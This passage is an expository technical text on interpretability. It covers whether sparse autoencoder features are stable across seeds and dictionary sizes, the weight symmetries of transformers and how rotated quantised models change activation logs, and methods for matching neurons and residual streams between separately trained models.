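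### Larger dictionaries split features and combine them

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features even when the seed has little effect. In feature splitting, one feature of a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

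Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) systematically examined whether sparse autoencoder features are stable units in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). Their autoencoders for layer 8 of GPT-2 small had between 768 and 98,304 features.

One test of completeness was to add features from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure the reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the smaller dictionary mostly lowered the error, which showed that the smaller dictionary was incomplete. Features similar to existing ones mostly raised it, because the reconstruction then included the same content twice, so they had to replace the similar features rather than be added to them. The threshold between the two groups was a cosine similarity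 of about 0.7 for GPT-2, but 0.4 was chosen for two Gemma Scope dictionaries, so 0.7 should not be treated as universal.

Some features of the larger dictionaries resembled several features of the smaller one, so they were combinations of features rather than splits. The sparsity requirement encourages this. For example, if a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can use six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with room for nine can give each combination its own feature, so that only one is active. The larger dictionary is sparser but has no single feature for "blue".

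Leask and colleagues looked for features that combine simpler ones by training a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. They conclude that the features are not atomic, and advise researchers to try autoencoders of several sizes and use the one that suits the task. The Einstein example alone doesn't quite establish that features are not atomic, because a genuine unit for Einstein could also point partly towards related concepts. The similarity between the parts and features found by smaller autoencoders is stronger evidence.

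A related problem makes zeros in a log hard to interpret. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a feature for words starting with "S" that may not activate on "short", because a special feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The log then records a zero for the property even though it is present in the text and in the stream.

### When two runs have to agree

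Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data determine its parameters. Barez and colleagues define this for autoencoders as recovering the true features that generated the activations, apart from their order and scale. For a real language model nobody has the true list. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a definition that one can test. Train two autoencoders independently on unlimited data from the same source, and let $f, f'$ be their encoders and $D, D'$ their dictionaries. The autoencoder is nearly identifiable if some reordering $\Pi$ of the features, with changes of sign allowed, gives

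$$\lVert f(x)-\Pi f'(x)\rVert \le \epsilon_z \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert D-D'\Pi^{\top}\rVert \le \epsilon_D$$

for practically every input $x$ and for small $\epsilon_z$ and $\epsilon_D$. The feature activations have to agree as well as the directions. Most earlier tests looked only at the directions.

That isn't enough, as four features of length 1 in three dimensions show:

$$d_1=(1,0,0),\quad d_2=(0,1,0),\quad d_3=(0.5,\,0.5,\,0.71),\quad d_4=(0.5,\,0.5,\,-0.71)$$

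Both $d_1+d_2$ and $d_3+d_4$ equal $(1,1,0)$. Two autoencoders could share this dictionary and each reconstruct the vector perfectly with two active features, but have no active feature in common. Nelson and colleagues prove that such dictionaries exist in general.

They also prove that near-identifiability holds under four conditions:

- The reconstruction error is low.
- For any two inputs that occur, the features active on either one are close to being at right angles to one another. Formally, any activations $z$ on those features satisfy $(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2 \le \lVert Dz\rVert^2 \le (1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$ for a small $\delta$. The example above fails badly, because $d_1+d_2-d_3-d_4$ is zero.
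- Features occur in varied combinations, so that no two of them always appear together.
- The strengths of the active features vary freely enough.

If the other conditions hold, the disagreement between runs shrinks to zero along with the reconstruction error.

The second condition is usable because it is restricted to combinations that occur. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites an older condition, under which the largest cosine between any two features, multiplied by one less than the number of active features, must stay below 1. With 64 active features, the largest cosine could be at most 0.016. But 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can't all keep their cosines below about 0.035, so they can't meet this condition. Song and colleagues rely on a theorem whose guarantee requires a training set of $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ suitable vectors, for $F$ features with $k$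 active. Their synthetic test, with 16 features and three active, would need about 940,000 vectors, though they got an average similarity of 0.97 with only 50,000. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the requirement is about $10^{363}$. Theorems of this kind explain why agreement is possible, but they don't guarantee it for a real autoencoder.

Nelson and colleagues changed the TopK autoencoder in three steps. They first allowed negative activations, since ordinary autoencoders often spend two entries on opposite directions. They then added a penalty that pushes features active together towards right angles, and called the result iSAE. Finally they replaced the one-step encoder with one that refines its answer over five steps (iSAE-ME). On synthetic data with randomly drawn features, the overlap between the active features of two runs rose from 0.11 with TopK to 0.997 with iSAE-ME. The results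 on Pythia-160M were much less tidy:

| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Mean cosine of matched features | Overlap of active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| with negative activations | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

The overlap is the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. With 40 active features per token, 0.398 means that about 23 of the 40 agree, and 0.631 means about 31. The simplest change gave the best result, and the penalty inspired by the theory made agreement across runs worse. The five-step encoder reconstructed best, but its runs agreed on which features were active slightly less often than those of plain TopK, although their activation values as a whole were closer together. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different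 solutions. On an image model, though, the penalty improved the overlap from 0.52 to 0.59.

### Useful descriptions, or imperfect estimates of real units?

Paulo and Belrose regard a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition", not a list of the features the model uses. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend presenting a dictionary as one valid approximation among several. Another view is that the model has definite units, and dictionaries trained with different seeds differ because the autoencoder is a noisy way of finding them, which better training could improve. Song and colleagues are closer to this view.

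The best evidence that the features are real units comes from a control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, and a much smaller share of the features was stable than in the trained GPT-2. So the stable features of the trained model reflect something it learned and are not just a product of the method. Scores for automatic descriptions couldn't have shown this, because they were also high for features of the random model.

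But stability doesn't prove that a feature is a unit of the model. If training for sparsity favours a "blue square" feature, it does so under every seed, and the feature could reappear in all 96 runs even if the model represents colour and shape separately. Unstable features can also be real, since the 20 synthetic features in the shared plane were real by construction and still failed to reappear.

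The evidence fits a mixed view better than either reading alone. A stable feature is a reasonable estimate of some structure in the activations, at the level of detail that the dictionary's size permits. An unstable feature's direction is at best a convenient description, and any real structure is more likely to be in the subspace around it. Determining whether the model uses a feature requires a further test, such as changing the feature and observing the output.

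### What to record with a feature activation

A log with entries such as "document 17, token 9, feature 4,211: 0.83" has to include the exact autoencoder file, preferably identified by a checksum, as well as the model and checkpoint. A name like "the layer 7 SAE" isn't enough when there are 96 such autoencoders. An autoencoder will run on vectors from any model of the same width, so a mix-up wouldn't cause an error.

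A layer number is ambiguous without the counting convention and the exact recording point. Braun and colleagues count layers from zero and record the residual stream before the attention of layer 6. Someone who recorded it after layer 6 would feed the autoencoder vectors that one more block had changed.

Normalisation is the easiest thing to get wrong. Nelson and colleagues scale every input to length 1 before encoding it. Gerasimov and colleagues standardise the inputs during training, then fold the mean and standard deviation into the autoencoder's weights, so the finished autoencoder takes the raw stream. Using the wrong convention, or a stream that TransformerLens has centred, can activate the wrong features without any warning. Activation strengths are also comparable only if the decoder columns are scaled by the same convention. For example, a column of length 2 with an activation of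 3 contributes the same vector as a column of length 1 in the same direction with an activation of 6.

The log should also include the rule that sets activations to zero. In BatchTopK autoencoders, the cut-off used in training depends on all the tokens in the batch, so whether a feature is on can depend on which other texts are present. Text length may also matter. Braun and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on short contexts failed on longer ones.

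If there is enough storage, it is safer to keep the stream vectors as well as the features. Anyone can then run a different autoencoder on the same recording, or check whether a feature also appears in an autoencoder trained with another seed. For GPT-2 small, the stream vectors take 768 numbers per token, compared with 128 for the values and indices of 64 features.

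## How can different weights compute the same thing?

Two autoencoders can reconstruct the same activations from different dictionaries. Similarly, a language model can produce the same outputs with different weights, but here one can derive exactly which weight changes preserve the outputs. Each such change, called a symmetry, alters some parts of an activation log but not others.

Most of the symmetries come from one piece of algebra. If two weight matrices follow each other with nothing in between, any invertible matrix $S$ fits into the gap together with its inverse:

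$$W_2 W_1 = (W_2 S^{-1})(S W_1)$$

The vector between the two matrices changes from $W_1x$ to $SW_1x$, but the result stays the same. If there is a function between the matrices, applying $S$ before it must give the same result as applying $S$ after it, and few matrices meet this condition. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) classifies symmetries by which matrices $S$ can be. If there is no nonlinear function between the two matrices, $S can be any invertible matrix, while RMSNorm allows only rotations and reflections. A function that acts on each entry separately, such as the $g$ of an MLP, allows little more than reordering the entries.

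### Neurons

Let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Since $g$ treats all entries alike, it makes no difference whether one reorders before or after applying it:

$$(W_{\text{out}}P^{\top})\,g(P\,W_{\text{in}}\,x) = W_{\text{out}}P^{\top}P\,g(W_{\text{in}}\,x) = W_{\text{out}}\,g(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

Any biases move with their rows. The only condition is that all neurons in the block use the same $g$. The 3,072 neurons in a block of GPT-2 small have $3{,}072!$ possible orders, a number with more than 9,000 digits. Each block's order can be chosen independently, according to *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). If neuron 305 moves to position 12, its logged activation moves to slot 12, and so does its logged gradient, according to *GradMetaNet* (Gelberg, Eitan and colleagues, 2025).

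Rescaling depends on the choice of $g$. For ReLU and any positive number $c$, $\operatorname{ReLU}(cz) = c\operatorname{ReLU}(z)$, so one can multiply a neuron's reading row by $c$ and divide its writing column by $c$:

$$\frac{w_{\text{out},u}}{c}\,\operatorname{ReLU}(c\,w_{\text{in},u}\cdot x) = w_{\text{out},u}\operatorname{ReLU}(w_{\text{in},u}\cdot x)$$

Both changes are easy to follow in the two-neuron MLP from the first section. Neuron A reads through $(1,0)$ and writes $(2,1)$, and neuron B reads through $(1,-1)$ and writes $(0,3)$. Swapping them puts B first. Doubling A's reading row and halving its writing column then gives

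$$W_{\text{in}}' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{out}}' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input $(1,2)$, the sums are $-1$ and $2$, so the logged activations are now $(0,2)$ instead of $(1,0)$. The output is $2\cdot(1,\,0.5) = (2,1)$, as before. For the input $(3,1)$, the logged activations change from $(3,2)$ to $(2,6)$, but the output is still $(6,9)$.

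*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (Mohan, 2026) derives both changes for a wider family of functions, which raise the positive part of each sum to a fixed power. With a squared ReLU, doubling the row multiplies the activation by four, so the column has to be divided by four. But GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that doesn't scale in this way. GELU turns a sum of 1 into 0.84 and a sum of 2 into 1.95. If the row were doubled and the column halved, a neuron whose sum had been 1 would write 0.98 times its old column instead of 0.84 times. GPT-2's neurons can therefore change places, but their activations have a fixed scale.

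Gated MLPs bring part of the freedom back, because only one of a neuron's two reading rows passes through $g$:

$$n_u = g(w_{\text{gate},u}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{up},u}\cdot x)$$

The gate row has a fixed scale if $g$ is a smooth function like GELU. The other row is outside $g$, so one can multiply it by any nonzero number $c$, including a negative one, and divide the writing column by $c$. With $c=-1$, a logged activation of 0.83 becomes $-0.83$ and the model's outputs stay the same. In a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with this sign change applied to Davies's "dog" neuron, clamping the neuron to a strongly positive value would suppress dogs. Interpreting a positive activation of a gated neuron therefore also requires the direction of its writing column.

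### Attention heads

A block adds up the outputs of its heads, so reordering them doesn't change the result as long as each head's four matrices move together. The 12 heads in each block of GPT-2 small can be ordered in about 479 million ways. Fewer orders work when query heads share keys and values. With 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, one can reorder the eight groups and the four query heads within each group, but a query head can't move to another group on its own. This leaves about $4\times10^{15}$ orders, compared with $3\times10^{35}$ without sharing.

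Inside a head, nothing nonlinear happens between the value matrix and the output matrix. The attention shares $a_{ij}$ are single numbers, so any invertible $S$ passes straight through the weighted sum:

$$(W_O S^{-1})\sum_j a_{ij}\,(S\,W_V)\,x_j = W_O \sum_j a_{ij}\,W_V x_j$$

Any value bias must also be multiplied by $S$. For a head of width 64, $S$ contains 4,096 freely chosen numbers. It can change every entry of a logged value vector, but not the product $W_O W_V$, which determines the head's output for given attention shares. Query heads that share a value head must also share $S$, as *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes, so each of their output matrices needs the same $S^{-1}$.

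Queries and keys enter the computation only through their dot product. If one multiplies the queries by an invertible matrix $\Lambda$, the keys need the inverse of its transpose:

$$(\Lambda W_Q x_i)\cdot(\Lambda^{-\top} W_K x_j) = (W_Qx_i)\cdot(W_Kx_j)$$

The product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ stays the same here. François and Ravera (2026) multiply queries and keys by the same matrix in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, so they list only rotations for this part of the head. Rotations are a special case of the formula because a rotation is its own inverse transpose. Zhao and colleagues give the general version.

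In GPT-2, a head's key bias can also change without affecting the attention shares. Adding a constant vector to the bias shifts all of a given query's pre-softmax scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels any shift that all the scores have in common.

The rotation that encodes word order in many models, called rotary position encoding or RoPE, puts something in the gap. With $R_{j-i}$ for the rotation that depends on the distance between two tokens, the score becomes $(W_Qx_i)^{\top}R_{j-i}(W_Kx_j)$. The change has to leave this the same at every distance:

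$$\Lambda^{\top}R_{j-i}\,\Lambda^{-\top} = R_{j-i}$$

This means $\Lambda^{\top}$ must commute with all the rotations. Each pair turns at its own speed, so a matrix that mixes two pairs doesn't commute with the rotations. We can only turn each pair by a fixed angle and scale it by $s$ in the queries and $1/s$ in the keys. For a head of width 128, this reduces the number of free choices from 16,384 to 128. *GaugeQuant* counts only the 64 angles because it considers only rotations. RoPE doesn't change the values, so $S$ remains as free as before. But it removes the freedom in the key bias, because the amount the bias adds would now depend on distance instead of being the same for all tokens.

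*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single attention layer with RoPE has no symmetries beyond those above, provided the weights meet two conditions. First, the four matrices of each head must have full rank, so that no part of the head's width goes unused. Second, the heads must compare tokens in different ways. If two heads always had identical attention shares, part of one head's work could be moved to the other, which would change the weights without any of the moves above. Trained weights should almost always meet both conditions, though they may come close to violating them. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list of symmetries for a whole deep network.

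### The residual stream

The largest symmetry is the one that leaves the residual stream without preferred axes, a rotation or reflection $R$ of the whole stream. It involves every module at once. Every matrix that writes to the stream becomes $RW$, and every matrix that reads from it becomes $WR^{\top}$. The token embeddings count as writing and the unembedding matrix as reading. RMSNorm lets the rotation through once one has folded away the gains, which would stretch each axis by a different factor:

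$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(Rz) = R\,\operatorname{RMSNorm}(z)$$

The result is a model of the same architecture with all its gains set to one. Unlike the reordering of neurons, $R$ must be the same in every block, because all modules add to the same stream.

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, so only rotations that keep the direction $(1,1,\dots,1)$ fixed leave the model's computation unchanged. In two dimensions, for example, subtracting the mean turns $(2,0)$ into $(1,-1)$. Rotating $(2,0)$ by 45 degrees gives $(1.41,\,1.41)$, and subtracting the mean from that gives $(0,0)$. Tran and colleagues mention a reparameterisation that avoids this restriction. If the modules write only vectors with mean zero, LayerNorm does the same as RMSNorm, so one can replace it with RMSNorm and then rotate freely. But that changes the model's code as well as its weights, so it isn't strictly a symmetry of the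 original architecture.

Post-norm blocks, such as those of OLMo 2, allow even fewer rotations because their gains cannot be folded into other weights. If all the gains differ in size, the only rotations left are those that reorder the residual stream's entries or flip their signs.

The stream in a pre-norm model can also be rescaled with almost no change to what the model computes. Doubling the embeddings and everything that the modules write doubles the stream at every depth, and the next normalisation cancels the doubling. The match is not quite exact because normalisation includes a small constant to prevent division by zero. The lengths of stream vectors are therefore comparable within one weight file but not necessarily between two.

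For Llama 3.1 8B, about 13 million numbers describe the continuous ways to change the weights without changing the function: 8.4 million for the rotation of the residual stream, 4.2 million for the value spaces, 459,000 for the scales of the gated neurons and 33,000 for queries and keys. That is less than 0.2% of the model's 8 billion weights, so the function still heavily constrains the weights as a whole. But a single rotation of the stream can change almost every individual weight.

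### What stays the same in a log

The table shows how each symmetry affects the quantities a log might contain and, for comparison, two products of weights. "Moved" means the same numbers appear at a different index. In the last column, the gains are already folded in both versions.

| Quantity | Reorder neurons | Rescale a neuron | Reorder heads | Change value space | Change query–key space | Rotate stream |
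|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scores (logits) | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| Attention shares | same | same | moved | same | same | same |
| Query or key vector | same | same | moved | same | changed | same |
| Value vector | same | same | moved | changed | same | same |
| Neuron activation | moved | scaled | same | same | same | same |
| What one neuron writes | moved | same | same | same | same | rotated |
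| Residual stream vector | same | same | same | same | same | rotated |
| Dot product of two stream vectors | same | same | same | same | same | same |
| $W_Q^{\top}W_K$ | same | same | moved | same | same | rotated |
| $W_OW_V$ | same | same | moved | same | same | rotated |

The two products in the last rows don't depend on the choices made inside a head, but they do depend on the stream's coordinates. Rotating the stream by $R$ turns $W_OW_V$ into $R\,W_OW_V R^{\top}$. With RoPE, determining the scores takes more than the single product $W_Q^{\top}W_K$. It takes the whole family $W_Q^{\top}R_{\tau}W_K$, with one matrix for each distance $\tau$.

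*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) examines published analyses for quantities that depend on such choices. One of its cases is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding some of the cached keys based on the cosine similarity between the keys of a head. Suppose two keys are $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0. Dividing the second entry of every key by ten and multiplying the second entry of every query by ten leaves all the attention scores unchanged, but the two keys become $(1,\,0.1)$ and $(1,\,-0.1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. RoPE doesn't prevent this if the two entries belong to different pairs, because each pair can be rescaled separately.

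Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works well in practice. Their objection is to explaining its success by the geometry of the keys, since a model with the same outputs could have a different geometry. They suggest another distance, here for attention without RoPE, which averages over the queries that actually occur:

$$d(k_1,k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\big[(q\cdot(k_1-k_2))^2\big]$$

This is the mean squared change in the attention score when one key replaces the other. It depends only on dot products of queries and keys, so it has the same value for every equivalent set of weights.

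If the stream is rotated, a sparse autoencoder whose weights are rotated to match keeps the same feature activations and the same squared reconstruction error. On a head's value vectors, however, $S$ can stretch some directions and shrink others. One can still convert an existing autoencoder so that it gives the same feature activations, but the squared error now counts some directions more or less than before. A newly trained autoencoder may therefore learn different features, even though the language model computes the same function.

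### Models that engineers rotate on purpose

These equivalent copies also exist in practice, because rotating a model makes it easier to quantise. A 4-bit number has only 16 levels, and their range has to include the vector's largest entry. In the vector $(20,\,1,\,-1,\,2)$, the outlier 20 makes the steps large. With seven steps from zero to 20, each step is 2.86, and both the 1 and the $-1$ round to zero. A suitable rotation turns the vector into $(11,\,8,\,10,\,11)$, which has the same length but reduces the step to 1.57. The rounding error, measured as the distance between the true and the rounded vector, falls from 1.65 to 0.59.

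Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues (2024), in *QuaRot*, apply this to whole models. Their rotations are Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign, so each new entry is an even mixture of the old ones. The method works as follows:

1. Fold the gains into the matrices that follow them.
2. Rotate the residual stream by one Hadamard matrix with randomly chosen signs, and build this rotation into every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it.
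3. Rotate the values inside each head and undo the rotation in the output matrix. A further step, computed while the model runs, mixes the heads with one another.
4. While the model runs, multiply the neuron activations by a Hadamard matrix just before $W_{\text{out}}$, which contains the inverse.
5. Also while the model runs, rotate the queries and keys after RoPE. Building this rotation into the weights isn't possible, because RoPE comes in between.
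6. Quantise the weights, and round the activations to 4 bits as they arise.

The 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B keeps 99% of the original's accuracy on standard tasks. Ashkboos and colleagues also plot the vectors entering the MLP in the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B, which have a few very large entries before rotation and none after. This agrees with the evidence that these outliers come from training with Adam and are tied to particular axes.

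SpinQuant, a related method, also rotates the weights in advance. *DartQuant* (2025), which describes its inference framework as identical to SpinQuant's, builds the rotation of the stream into the weights. Like QuaRot and SpinQuant, *ConQuR* (2026) adds rotations while the model runs, one after RoPE and one before $W_{\text{out}}$.

A provider that serves a model in this form runs something close to the published model, but its log of the residual stream is in different coordinates. The answers are the same apart from rounding, so a customer can't tell from them that the model has been rotated. Production tools mostly record the residual stream, and an SAE trained on the published model would return meaningless features for the rotated version. Repairing the log requires the provider's $R$, because multiplying each logged vector by $R^{\top}$ restores the original coordinates, up to quantisation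 error. QuaRot chooses the signs at random, so two people who quantise the same model may need different matrices.

Only some of the other activations in such a log are unchanged. *DFRot* (2024) shows for Llama's architecture that rotating the stream leaves the hidden activations of the MLP unchanged, so neuron 305 keeps its index. But this holds only for activations recorded before step 4. A hook on the input of $W_{\text{out}}$, normally a good place to record neurons, would return mixtures of all the neurons in the block, with the usual shape and label. Cached keys are also rotated, although their dot products with the queries are still correct.

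Rotation can also cause a false alarm in the checks that compare a log with a rerun. TOPLOC compares the positions and values of the 128 largest activations, and a rotation changes both. An honest provider with rotated weights would fail unless it undid the rotation before making the fingerprint. The random projections in Activation-DiFR have the same problem. Token-DiFR compares token choices, which rotation affects only through rounding.

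### Why a single weight file gives an unambiguous log

Each log entry still has a definite source, even though other weights can compute the same thing. A weight file contains one order of neurons, one basis for each head and one set of axes for the stream, so the value in slot 305 comes from row 305 of that file. A rotated version of the model is a different file with a different log, which is correct for that file.

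A statement about one weight file can become ambiguous when applied to another. "Neuron 305 has an activation of 0.83 on this token" is true of one file. "The model has a neuron that writes this vector on this token" remains true if the neurons are reordered or rescaled, but the vector must be converted to the new coordinates if the residual stream has been rotated. "The model assigns this token a probability of 40%" is true of all equivalent files.

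Yao and colleagues consider the objection that training produces one specific set of weights, so the geometry of those weights is a fact about the actual model. They agree, but argue that it is a fact about those weights and not about the function the model computes. Anyone who wants to generalise from it should first show that it recurs across seeds and training runs. The objection is right for tracing a logged value, because the task is to find the weights in one file. Their reply matters for a claim such as "keys in this kind of head point in similar directions", which people usually mean to apply beyond one file.

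If the change between two files is known, translation is routine, but directions that someone adds to an activation and directions that someone reads with follow different rules. Suppose the value vectors of a head change from $v$ to $Sv$. A vector $a$ that a researcher adds to the values becomes $Sa$. A probe, which is a vector $w$ that reads out a property through the dot product $w\cdot v$, becomes $S^{-\top}w$, since

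$$(S^{-\top}w)\cdot(Sv) = w\cdot v$$

The rules for transforming an added vector and a probe are the same when $S$ is a rotation, so it is easy to overlook the difference between them. If $S$ doubles the first entry, the first entry of the added vector must be doubled, while that of the probe must be halved.

The change from one set of weights to the other is known in some cases, such as folded weights, a quantised copy with a recorded rotation, or a file in which someone has reordered the neurons. Two models trained from different seeds are harder to compare because there is no record of the change, so it has to be estimated from the weights or activations. An exact change may not even exist, since separately trained models rarely compute exactly the same function.

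## How are units matched between separately trained models?

When two models are trained from different seeds, it isn't known in advance which neurons in one correspond to which neurons in the other. The simplest way to look for pairs is to run the same text through both models and compare their recorded activations. If a neuron in one model is active on the same tokens as a neuron in the other, the two may serve the same function. This method assumes very little about the models. Other methods assume that the two residual streams differ by a rotation, or that the weights differ mainly by their symmetries, and they can match more if the assumption holds.

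### Correlating neurons over the same text

Let $n_u(t)$ be the activation of neuron $u$ in the first model at token $t$, with mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$ over $N$ tokens, and mark the second model's values with a dash. The Pearson correlation of two neurons is

$$\rho_{uv} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\frac{n_u(t)-\mu_u}{\sigma_u}\cdot\frac{n'_v(t)-\mu'_v}{\sigma'_v}$$

The correlation is 1 when the two activations rise and fall exactly together. Moving a neuron to another slot or multiplying its activation by a positive number doesn't change the correlation. For example, in the altered copy of the two-neuron MLP, the neurons are swapped and neuron A's reading row is doubled. On the inputs $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(2,0)$, neuron A's activations in the original are 1, 3 and 2. In the copy, the activations are 0, 2 and 2 in slot 1, and 2, 6 and 4 in slot 2. A's correlation is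 0.87 with slot 1 and exactly 1 with slot 2, so A is now in slot 2.

In gated MLPs a neuron's sign is arbitrary too, so the absolute value of the correlation is a safer measure. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) uses absolute correlations to match features of multimodal models one to one, with the same assignment procedure that researchers use for SAE features. Many studies use a simpler rule and keep a pair only if each unit is the other's best match. Greedy matching, which repeatedly takes the most similar remaining pair, would also find every such pair. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026), which compares SAE features before and after pruning, therefore treats the mutual-best-match rule as the most conservative of its three matching rules.

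The highest of many thousands of correlations will be fairly high by chance, so every method needs a baseline. Shuffling the tokens gives a poor baseline, because neighbouring tokens are related and activations often stay high for several tokens in a row. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* handles a similar problem in recordings made over episodes of *Friends*. It shifts all of one model's recordings in time by the same amount and repeats the matching, for 12,044 different shifts. This preserves the runs of high activation but breaks the alignment between the models.

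A high correlation between two neurons' activations shows that they are active on the same tokens, but they could still write different things to their models' residual streams.

### How many neurons recur

The standard reference on recurring neurons is Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They used five GPT-2 models of each of two sizes, with the same architecture and training data but different seeds, and correlated every pair of neurons over 100 million tokens. For each neuron of one model they took its best match in each of the other four. They then subtracted the best correlation $\bar\rho$ that it reached with randomly mixed versions of those models' layers, in which no entry is a real neuron:

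$$\varrho_u = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_v \rho^{(m)}_{uv} - \max_v \bar\rho^{(m)}_{uv}\Big)$$

A neuron counts as universal in this study if this excess is above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small and 1.3% in Pythia-160M. Universal neurons tend to have large weights and to be active rarely, and most have a clear description. One is almost always active when the previous token contains a comma and almost never otherwise, and another is active in medical texts. A neuron's best match is usually at a similar depth in the other model.

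Gurnee and colleagues concede that the 0.5 threshold has no principled basis, and the share of neurons counted as universal depends heavily on it. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, found 11.3% of neurons universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6, in five GPT-2 small models about three quarters of the way through training. They counted matches with one other model at a time instead of averaging over four. They also report that setting all universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, while setting all the others to zero changed them very little. Taken literally, this means that GPT-2 small would make nearly the same predictions without 94% of its neurons, which is hard to believe. The result needs replication.

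Larger models have more recurring neurons, but these make up a smaller share of the total. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, compared models from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families, with up to 30 billion parameters, over about 10 million tokens. They counted pairs of neurons that were each other's best match. The count grew as a power of the number of neurons, with an exponent between 0.5 and 0.7. The models range from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. With an exponent of 0.6, this 50-fold increase in neurons gives about ten times as many matches, so the matched share falls to about a fifth of its initial value. Untrained networks gave few matches and no trend, so the larger pool of candidates does not explain the growth in matches.

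Dravid and colleagues attribute the falling share to superposition. A feature important enough to have its own neuron is likely to have one in every model, whereas less important features share neurons in combinations that differ from model to model. The unmatched 95% or more may therefore include many features that both models represent, but not on single neurons. Earlier work cited by Gurnee and colleagues similarly found that networks learned the same low-dimensional subspaces but different axes within them.

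### Fitting a rotation between two residual streams

Correlating single entries doesn't help with the residual stream, which has no preferred axes by design. Many researchers instead compute one score for a whole layer. Let $A$ and $B$ hold the activations of two models on the same text, one column per token, with the mean subtracted. A common score, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), is

$$\text{CKA}(A,B) = \frac{\lVert AB^{\top}\rVert_F^2}{\lVert AA^{\top}\rVert_F\,\lVert BB^{\top}\rVert_F}$$

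where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Replacing $B$ by a rotated version $RB$ changes none of the three terms. A model and its rotated copy therefore score 1, although their individual entries don't correspond. For the same reason, the score can't reveal which rotation separates them. It can support a claim that layer 5 of one model resembles layer 6 of another, but not that any unit in one corresponds to any unit in the other.

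To carry a direction from one model to the other, one needs the rotation itself. Finding it is known as the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has an exact solution. We look for the rotation or reflection $R$ that brings $RB$ as close as possible to $A$:

$$\min_{R}\;\lVert RB - A\rVert_F^2 \quad\text{with}\quad R^{\top}R = I$$

1. Multiply out the square. Since $R$ preserves lengths, the only term that depends on it is $-2\operatorname{tr}(RBA^{\top})$, so we have to make this trace as large as possible.
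2. Compute the singular value decomposition $AB^{\top} = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries.
3. The trace then equals $\operatorname{tr}(U^{\top}RV\,\Sigma)$. The matrix $U^{\top}RV$ is orthogonal, so none of its diagonal entries can exceed 1, and the trace is largest when they all equal 1.
4. This happens when $U^{\top}RV$ is the identity, which gives $R = UV^{\top}$.

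Suppose two tokens have the activations $(2,0)$ and $(0,1)$ in the first model and $(0,2)$ and $(-1,0)$ in the second. Then

$$AB^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

and $R$ turns $(0,2)$ into $(2,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ into $(0,1)$. Here the fit is perfect. For real models it won't be, and the formula returns a best rotation even if the two streams have nothing in common, so the fit still has to pass a test.

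### Nine Pythia models and one rotation each

*Polymorphism Is Rotation*, a May 2026 preprint (McCann, 2026), makes the most ambitious claim for this method. It argues that separately trained transformers compute the same function in residual streams that differ by a uniformly random rotation. The main test uses nine public versions of Pythia-70m, trained from different seeds, whose residual streams have 512 entries. McCann trained separate SAEs on each version at several points in the stream, each with 4,096 features, eight times the number of entries.

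At intermediate layers, at least 99% of features had a counterpart in the other model's dictionary with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. But when McCann ran one model's SAE on another's activations, it mostly failed to reconstruct them. Explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the mean, fell as low as $-2.11$, which means about three times the squared error of predicting the mean. After a single Procrustes rotation of the activations, the same SAE reconstructed them well. The ranges in the table cover the different points in the stream.

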